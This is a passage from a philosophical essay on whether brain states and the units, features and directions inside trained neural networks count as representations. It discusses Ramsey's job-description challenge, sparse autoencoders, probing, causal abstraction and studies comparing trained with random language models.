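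Heemskerk argues that only content distinguishes the two kinds of cell, because both compute a dot product. But a small example suggests that they also compute different functions. Suppose a face has a shape value of 3 and an appearance value of 5. A cell with weights of 1 and 0 responds with 3, and a cell with weights of 0 and 1 responds with 5. These are different functions of the same two numbers, much as doubling and tripling are different functions although both are multiplication.

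Heemskerk anticipates this reply and answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which come from how each cell responds to external features. That is true, but how researchers discovered a function's weights doesn't change which function it is. To explain face recognition, we also need to know that the first number stands for shape, and Egan would put that fact in the ecological component.

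He also imagines that all faces become flat and each starts to emit its own sound, so that sound content replaces shape content. The animal then either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them by a different strategy, so he concludes that a change in content changes the system. But he accepts that the cell's mathematical function would have to change too, so the case fails to separate content from function, which he needed it to do.

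His argument about decoding is better. Suppose a neuron fires at 50 spikes a second for green and 100 for blue, but the cells it feeds respond to any rate above 50 just as they do to 50. An experimenter can use the neuron's activity to distinguish the colours, but the rest of the brain can't. That limit is a fact about the brain, so theorists' purposes alone don't determine which contents are reasonable.

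This gives a different verdict on the random unit. Its combination of picture, rule and reward is precise enough to be a content, and an experimenter can decode it. But a readout trained on a task usually adds up many units to recover something else, such as which way to look. If nothing downstream recovers this unit's combination, that combination isn't its content, for a reason that has nothing to do with captions. The case for gain fields is stronger, since Pouget and Sejnowski at least specify how a readout could recover locations from them. Chang and Tsao's claim is also still a hypothesis. They reconstructed faces from about 200 cells and inferred that the brain probably uses a similar method.

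Heemskerk's case doesn't force Egan to give up her view that "shape" is a gloss, since she could add the limits of the downstream cells to her theory proper. He does weaken the suggestion that content depends mostly on what readers find intuitive. He also agrees with her that "face" is a gloss here, because Chang and Tsao never define it.

### Realism about the explanation

Richmond asks what the concept of representation lets scientists do, and answers that it lets them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. He thinks both sides start from the wrong question. They argue about whether brain states have a special property because they assume that representational explanations work by attributing one.

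Richmond thinks neuroscientists use relations in the environment as models of the brain's causal structure. If you found an unfamiliar computer on a beach, you might do the same with logic. You could think of the computer's electrical pulses as 1s and 0s, use logic as a model of the wiring, and check whether the wiring behaved as the model predicted. Researchers also did this with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device with gears, when they used the motions of the sun and moon to work out its parts.

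He calls himself a realist because he thinks that the neurons and processes exist and that the explanations can be true. Biologists can explain how felled trees affect fish without a definition of "tree" or "fish", and in his view neuroscientists don't need a definition of "representation" either. Manipulating a representation doesn't show that there is a property of being a representation, just as stubbing your toe on a tree doesn't show what all trees have in common.

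On Richmond's account, the facts constrain the verdict more than the word "pragmatic" suggests. Activity in a rodent's hippocampus correlates with both the animal's location and its upcoming turn. But the correlation with the turn arises only because animals tend to move to one side before they turn, so location makes the better model. For gain fields, the relevant model is the sum of retinal location and eye position. If the eye-position signal lags behind the eye, that model is wrong about the period just after a saccade, however convenient it is. For the random unit, no relation in the environment makes a better model than the list of weights, so there is little reason to describe the unit in representational terms.

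Richmond sets Ramsey's challenge aside more openly than Egan does, saying that there is no question of whether receptors really are representations, only whether it helps to think of them that way. A realist will ask why the environment is such a good model of some brain states and such a poor one of others. Richmond mentions that evolution and design can give a system the structure of its environment, but considers them neither necessary nor sufficient. Shea, by contrast, locates content in the reason such a model succeeds.

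### What researchers mean by the word

Philosophers on both sides appeal to scientific practice, so it matters what scientists mean by "represents". Favela and Machery (2023) studied this with a survey, reported in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They sent 14,338 emails and advertised online, but university servers blocked many of the emails. The survey was completed by 736 people. The analysis excluded those who failed certain checks and anyone who wasn't a neuroscientist, psychologist or philosopher.

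Participants read four short descriptions of experiments in which brain activity responded to pictures. They rated on a seven-point scale whether the activity represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it or processed it. In three of the studies, participants saw one of two versions.

| What the study varied | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|
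| A single neuron or a whole brain area | Very little |
| An area that responds only to faces, or to houses too | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; no significant effect for neuroscientists |
| A mere correlation, or an area shown as part of a wider network | None found |

In the fourth study, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation.

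In Favela and Machery's survey, a very large majority said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists considered whether particular brain activity "represents" a stimulus, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposing camps. They were more willing to say that the activity responded to the stimulus or processed it. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise to settle disputes about what a brain area represents, and that scientists should consider reforming or dropping it.

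On a more charitable reading, participants gave middle answers because most of the descriptions offered little more than tuning data, and someone who shares Ramsey's doubts about covariation should hesitate to infer representation from that. The third study counts against this reading, because information about a wider network made no difference. But being part of a network doesn't show that the network uses the activity as a sign of a face, so even a careful participant might have remained undecided. Richmond complains that such surveys ask what scientists think a representation is, when it would be more useful to study how they use the concept.

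Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa would keep the term "representation", and they attribute its ambiguity to the unfinished state of the science. They argue that a concept can guide research towards a goal, in this case explaining cognitive capacities, before anyone knows how to reach it. Even the capacities are loosely defined, since "working memory" can mean several things. Biologists have long worked with an imprecise concept of homology for similar reasons. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa still reject using the word "representation" merely for professional advantage.

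A reader of their essay asked how scientists will recognise success if the goal is unspecified. A partial answer is that researchers can tell when they can predict and control a capacity, even if they can't yet say what form the full explanation will take.

Unsettled usage only weakly supports deflation, because people can be confused about a property that exists. Even if every neuroscientist used "represents" in the same precise way, Egan could still argue that their theories explain just as much without the word. The preference for causal words fits her view that scientists can state a theory without mentioning content, but the same people overwhelmingly said that cognition involves representations.

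The survey is a bigger problem for realists who hope to derive a theory of content from scientific practice. If most researchers have no settled view about function or error, realists can't derive one from the way researchers talk. These realists would have to rely on particular studies that specify what the brain decodes and how, which studies of mixed-selective neurons seldom do.

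## Applying the tests to units and features of trained networks

Ramsey's doubts about network models go back to the 1980s, and NETtalk, one of the best-known networks of that decade, shows why he had them. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built it to pronounce written English. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, with a layer of hidden units in between. Nobody specified what these units should respond to. After training the network by backpropagation, Sejnowski and Rosenberg grouped the patterns of hidden activity by similarity and found that the patterns for vowels separated from those for consonants.

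The grouping of vowels and consonants in NETtalk's hidden layer is evidence that the layer's activity covaried with the difference between them, but not that the layer represented it. NETtalk had to turn vowels into one family of sounds and consonants into another, so its hidden activity would probably have differed between them even if the hidden units were relays. To meet Ramsey's challenge, someone who calls the units representations must still explain what they do that a relay doesn't.

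Modern language models have far more units than NETtalk, and researchers have better methods for studying their internals. Most of this research no longer focuses on single units.

### Conjunctive units, polysemantic units and superposition

A conjunctive unit responds to one condition that has several parts, such as picture A under the associative rule. Its activity picks out a single situation, though the unit may be hard to describe. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated conditions. If a unit in a language model responds to legal language, to DNA sequences and to French, its activity leaves open which of the three has occurred.

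This is a case of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren (2026) apply to neural networks in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. The imagined neuron that fired at both snakes and garden hoses raised the same problem, because covariation doesn't settle whether a neuron has a narrow content with some errors or a broad content with none. For the polysemantic unit, the content "law, DNA or French" fits the data perfectly but explains very little, because the model has to continue a contract, a gene sequence and a French novel in different ways.

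A common explanation of polysemantic units is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activity, with directions that are not all at right angles. For example, two units whose activity can be positive or negative can store three features in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for legal language, (−0.5, 0.87) for DNA and (−0.5, −0.87) for French. When several features are present, the units' activity is the sum of those features' directions. To read out a feature, a later unit multiplies each unit's activity by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adds the results.

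| Present in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for law | Reading for DNA | Reading for French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| DNA | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Law and DNA | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the readouts are right in the first four rows but wrong in the last, where the three directions cancel. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few occur together.

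Unit 1's activity is a weighted sum of the effects of all three features. In neuroscience terms, it has linear mixed selectivity, whereas a conjunctive unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Neither unit in the table is a good candidate for representing legal language on its own across all these texts. A direction is a better candidate, but like a unit, it can be a mere receptor.

### What a sparse autoencoder extracts

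Researchers who accept superposition need a way to find the directions. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first network's activity. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard method. The autoencoder approximates each pattern of activity *x* as a sum of learned directions *d*, each multiplied by a strength *z* that is never negative:

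*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

There are many more directions than units, often 32 times as many. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, which in the simplest version is a constant λ times the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero for any given input.

The two-unit example shows why the penalty is essential. The network produces the point (1, 0) for legal language at strength 1, but it would also produce that point for legal language at strength 2 together with DNA and French at strength 1 each. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so it favors the first. This is usually right if features are sparse, but it would be wrong for a French legal judgment about DNA evidence that had the second set of strengths. The autoencoder's results therefore depend partly on an assumption about how the network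 stores information.

Researchers call the results "features". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word sometimes means something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. The first is a vehicle and the second is a content. An autoencoder supplies only candidate vehicles. A person or another language model supplies the content by looking at the texts that activate a direction most and suggesting what they have in common.

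The candidates also depend on the researchers' settings. Different settings may split one broad feature into several narrow ones, and nobody has a principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues think a network might have no single correct decomposition, and different ones could suit different purposes, so this may not be a defect. That is reasonable advice for researchers, but if two decompositions predict different outputs when someone changes one feature, they can't both be right about what the network uses.

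### Taking a candidate feature through the tests

Suppose a language model has to continue the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". The verb should be "are", because the subject is plural. Researchers find a direction along which activity is usually positive when the subject is plural and negative when it is singular.

Researchers might find a feature with a probe, a decoder trained on the model's activity. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with the long tradition of theories on which a state represents by carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. A successful probe meets the standard of at least the simplest versions of those theories. It doesn't meet Ramsey's job description challenge, because the network may never use the information that the probe reads.

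The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter standard for language models in 2023. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the wording of her first two criteria, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises all three:

- **Information.** The pattern of activity carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
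- **Misrepresentation.** The activity could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

The second criterion requires the system to use the *information*, so having an effect is not enough. Researchers usually look for effects by removing a direction or by adding it where it was absent. Both methods can mislead when directions overlap. In the two-unit example, erasing the direction for legal language sets unit 1 to zero, which lowers the reading for DNA from 1 to 0.75 in a text that contains only DNA. Adding the direction for legal language to that text instead lowers the reading for DNA to 0.5. A model might therefore get worse at DNA when a researcher removes or adds "legal language". Directions in a large network are usually much closer to perpendicular, so any two interfere less, but there are many more of them.

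Even a clean removal doesn't settle what the direction represents. In most short sentences, the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so the direction in the example might track the number of the nearest noun rather than the subject. Removing it would disturb the choice of verb either way. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding makes this kind of objection to iterative null-space projection, a method that repeatedly finds and erases whatever a linear probe can use to read a property. She argues that the method can't distinguish the proposed content from a confounding one.

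Swapping values works better here because the effect should depend on which noun the direction tracks. Researchers could run the model on "The key to the cabinets", record the activity along the direction, and insert that value while the model reads "The keys to the cabinet". If the direction tracks the subject, the inserted value is singular and should push the model towards "is". If it tracks the nearest noun, the inserted value is plural and should push the model towards "are".

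The same phrase shows what Harding's third criterion is for. Suppose the model wrongly writes "is" and the direction reads singular. The direction is wrong if it represents the number of the subject, but if it represents the number of the nearest noun, it is correct and the model used it wrongly. *Representation in large language models* leaves misrepresentation out of its own account, because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* calls the criterion redundant for its purposes. Leaving it out is defensible, because once information and use have settled that the content is the subject's number, a singular reading for "keys" is already an error. But the criterion is still a useful check on whether information and use have settled the content.

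A relay for the subject's number would also pass the swap test. To answer Ramsey, a defender has to add something like Shea's account. Training rewarded the model for predicting the next word, and the direction's relation to the subject helps explain why the model gets the verbs right. This explanation depends on the model's success at the task, so it is available for this hypothetical direction but would not be for a network that had learned nothing.

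### Readable features without learning

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for features in networks of that kind. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, language models from 2023, with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with several untrained versions. One version had the weights from before any training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In some of these, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word). In a control, they gave a token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

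They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A larger language model wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the explanation to predict whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. A feature scored well if these predictions were accurate.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text didn't change this pattern in the models that the researchers checked.

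One feature in an untrained model responded to the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, essays that need proofreading, or a driver's licence and insurance papers. The feature was easy to explain because it followed a single token. A random network responds to the same token with similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find that pattern. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks either preserve sparse structure in their inputs or increase it, but don't settle which. Random expansion in brains also preserves distinctions without learning them.

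Heap and colleagues also found that trained and random models differed in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, whereas features of random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Some features of the trained models were spread over many tokens and still had good explanations, such as one that was active for words to do with economic development. Training therefore produced more abstract features, but the average scores did not reflect this.

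The study covers one family of models and one explanation procedure, and it doesn't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks. Other researchers had found clearer differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess games. But the result does show that a feature's having a clear meaning to us isn't enough to infer that the network uses it as a representation. The random models predicted text very badly, so they had no success that the "papers" feature could help explain.

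Korznikov and colleagues made the opposite comparison. They used a trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, the directions stayed fixed at their random starting values, and in another they could move by up to about 37 degrees. A third version fixed the part of the autoencoder that determines which inputs activate each feature. The main tests used Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 model with about 2 billion parameters, and autoencoders with 73,728 features.

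| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activity reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading properties from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row, which matters most for the job description challenge, reports a causal test of whether researchers can use features to make precise changes to what the model does. Largely random directions did as well as learned ones. An experimenter can therefore control a network using directions that the network itself doesn't use as separate parts.

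The random versions were only partly random, because the researchers still trained the rest of each autoencoder, and 37 degrees leaves some room for learning. The results are also better evidence about the tests than about the network. In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activity they had generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they recovered were the common ones.

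### Mappings that fit almost anything

Researchers can test whether a whole network carries out a certain algorithm, instead of looking for features one by one. In this approach, called causal abstraction, they pair the algorithm's variables with parts of the network's activity. They test the pairing by taking the value of a part from one input and inserting it while the network processes another. The swap succeeds if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. This looks like the kind of evidence that the verb example required.

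The result depends on which pairings researchers allow. Most use linear ones, in which a variable corresponds to one or more directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that a suitable pairing then exists between any algorithm and any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
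- Each layer has a different state for every input.
- Each layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody interferes.

The second assumption is important because, if every input leaves its own distinct trace, a sufficiently complicated mapping can act as a lookup table. It can sort the traces by the value of any variable the researcher chooses and, after a swap, put the network into whichever state produces the output that the algorithm specifies. The swap then succeeds because of the mapping, but the researcher credits the network.

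Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are either both matched or both mismatched. With a flexible mapping, swaps succeeded more than 80% of the time in a small network with random weights. Another task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two names. In Pythia models with random weights, swaps succeeded 100% of the time, although those models couldn't do the task at all. So the practical result holds even for networks that break the fifth assumption.

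The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, the flexible mapping failed. A researcher can therefore reject some empty mappings by testing them on new cases. In the task with pairs, the mappings never did much better than 50% for an algorithm that had to copy its first input, probably because they were too small.

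The same experiments contain a better positive case. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to perfect only after full training, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's ability. Swapping the relevant part of the activity then made the model name the other person, as the proposed content predicts. These results come much closer than a high readability score to showing that the model uses the activity because of what it covaries with. A sceptic can object that the linear mappings sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. The evidence would be stronger if the swaps also worked with new names.

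Whether researchers may insist on linear mappings is a separate question. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and they admit that they can't formally justify why they are inclined to trust the linear results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do provide examples. Another reason to insist on linear mappings is that later parts of a network start by taking weighted sums, so they can use a direction immediately, while using a lookup table would require machinery that the network may not have.

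Work on more recent models has the same gap between effect and content. Williams and colleagues discuss a 2025 study in which Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested whether language models can report on states that researchers inject into them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argued that the results show that models can detect interference, but not that they have direct access to the injected content. Williams and colleagues also describe a more favourable case, in which Marks and Tegmark (2024) followed up on criticism of probes that were said to find language models' "beliefs". They tested the probes on new datasets and intervened on the models' activity to check that it influenced answers in the right way.

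### Doubts about units, and how states could acquire content

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two senses in which a network might represent. In the functional sense, a representation is an internal state that helps a system do something, and he thinks it is trivially true that networks have those. In the relational sense, a network represents its subject matter as a scientific model does, and he asks how finely its parts correspond to that subject matter. Nearly every variable in a simple regression corresponds to something in the world, whereas most parts of a highly idealised model correspond to nothing in particular. Duede thinks deep networks are like the idealised model, and that nobody has good reason to believe that their units and weights stand for separate aspects of what they model.

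One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts how much energy it takes to form a material. Researchers reported that its first layer grouped chemical elements as the periodic table does and that later layers responded to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned chemistry. Duede replies that they assume what they need to show, since each layer transforms the one before whether or not it represents anything about the elements. He also argues that in a fully distributed network, every unit contributes to every content. A small change in the training data can then alter what each unit contributes, so units have no stable meanings.

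Ramsey would deny that the functional question is trivial, since it is the one he is asking. Duede's argument from distribution depends on every unit contributing to everything. If that were so, a targeted change to the network should be impossible, and researchers can test that. As in the signal flags example, a meaning can still be a meaning even if another round of training would have made it different. But Duede's caution about single units is well founded. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reaches a similar view after reviewing experiments on networks. He requires that a part of a network be active when the concept applies, and that removing or changing the part disrupt what the network does with the concept. He finds that units with familiar labels are often only weakly active for the labelled thing and fail the second condition.

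His two conditions may still be too easy to meet. The constant unit *k* in the earlier circuit was always on, and removing it ruined the readout. It would meet both conditions unless the first also requires a unit to be less active when the concept doesn't apply.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are more optimistic about networks, though their argument isn't specifically about units. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they ask how a language model's states could be about the world when the model has dealt only with text. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they distinguish five kinds of grounding and consider the most important to be referential grounding, which connects a state to what it refers to. They argue that some models trained only on text can have referential grounding through the right causal and historical relations. They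 take no position on whether such models understand language or have minds.

Training after the first stage may strengthen the connection between a model's internal states and the world. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. If raters prefer true answers, training can preserve an internal state because of how it relates to the world, not only because it helps predict words. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models can achieve referential grounding in limited domains without this feedback training.

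This account is compatible with Duede's scepticism, because a direction or a larger pattern could acquire content through training even if no unit had content of its own. The features of Heap and colleagues' random models had readable explanations but no history of success, so they had no content of this kind.

The appeal to history is the weak point. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model, the two networks would give the same answers, and every swap would have the same effect in both. Landau and Keren discuss a similar case, Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a perfect copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. According to them, Shea accepts that such a copy would have no settled contents at first but would acquire them as it learned from feedback. Ramsey asks what a state does in its system, and on that test it is hard to see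 why the accidental network's states would have a different job from the trained one's. Anyone who thinks they do must hold that what makes a state a representation depends partly on something an experimenter could not find by examining the network.
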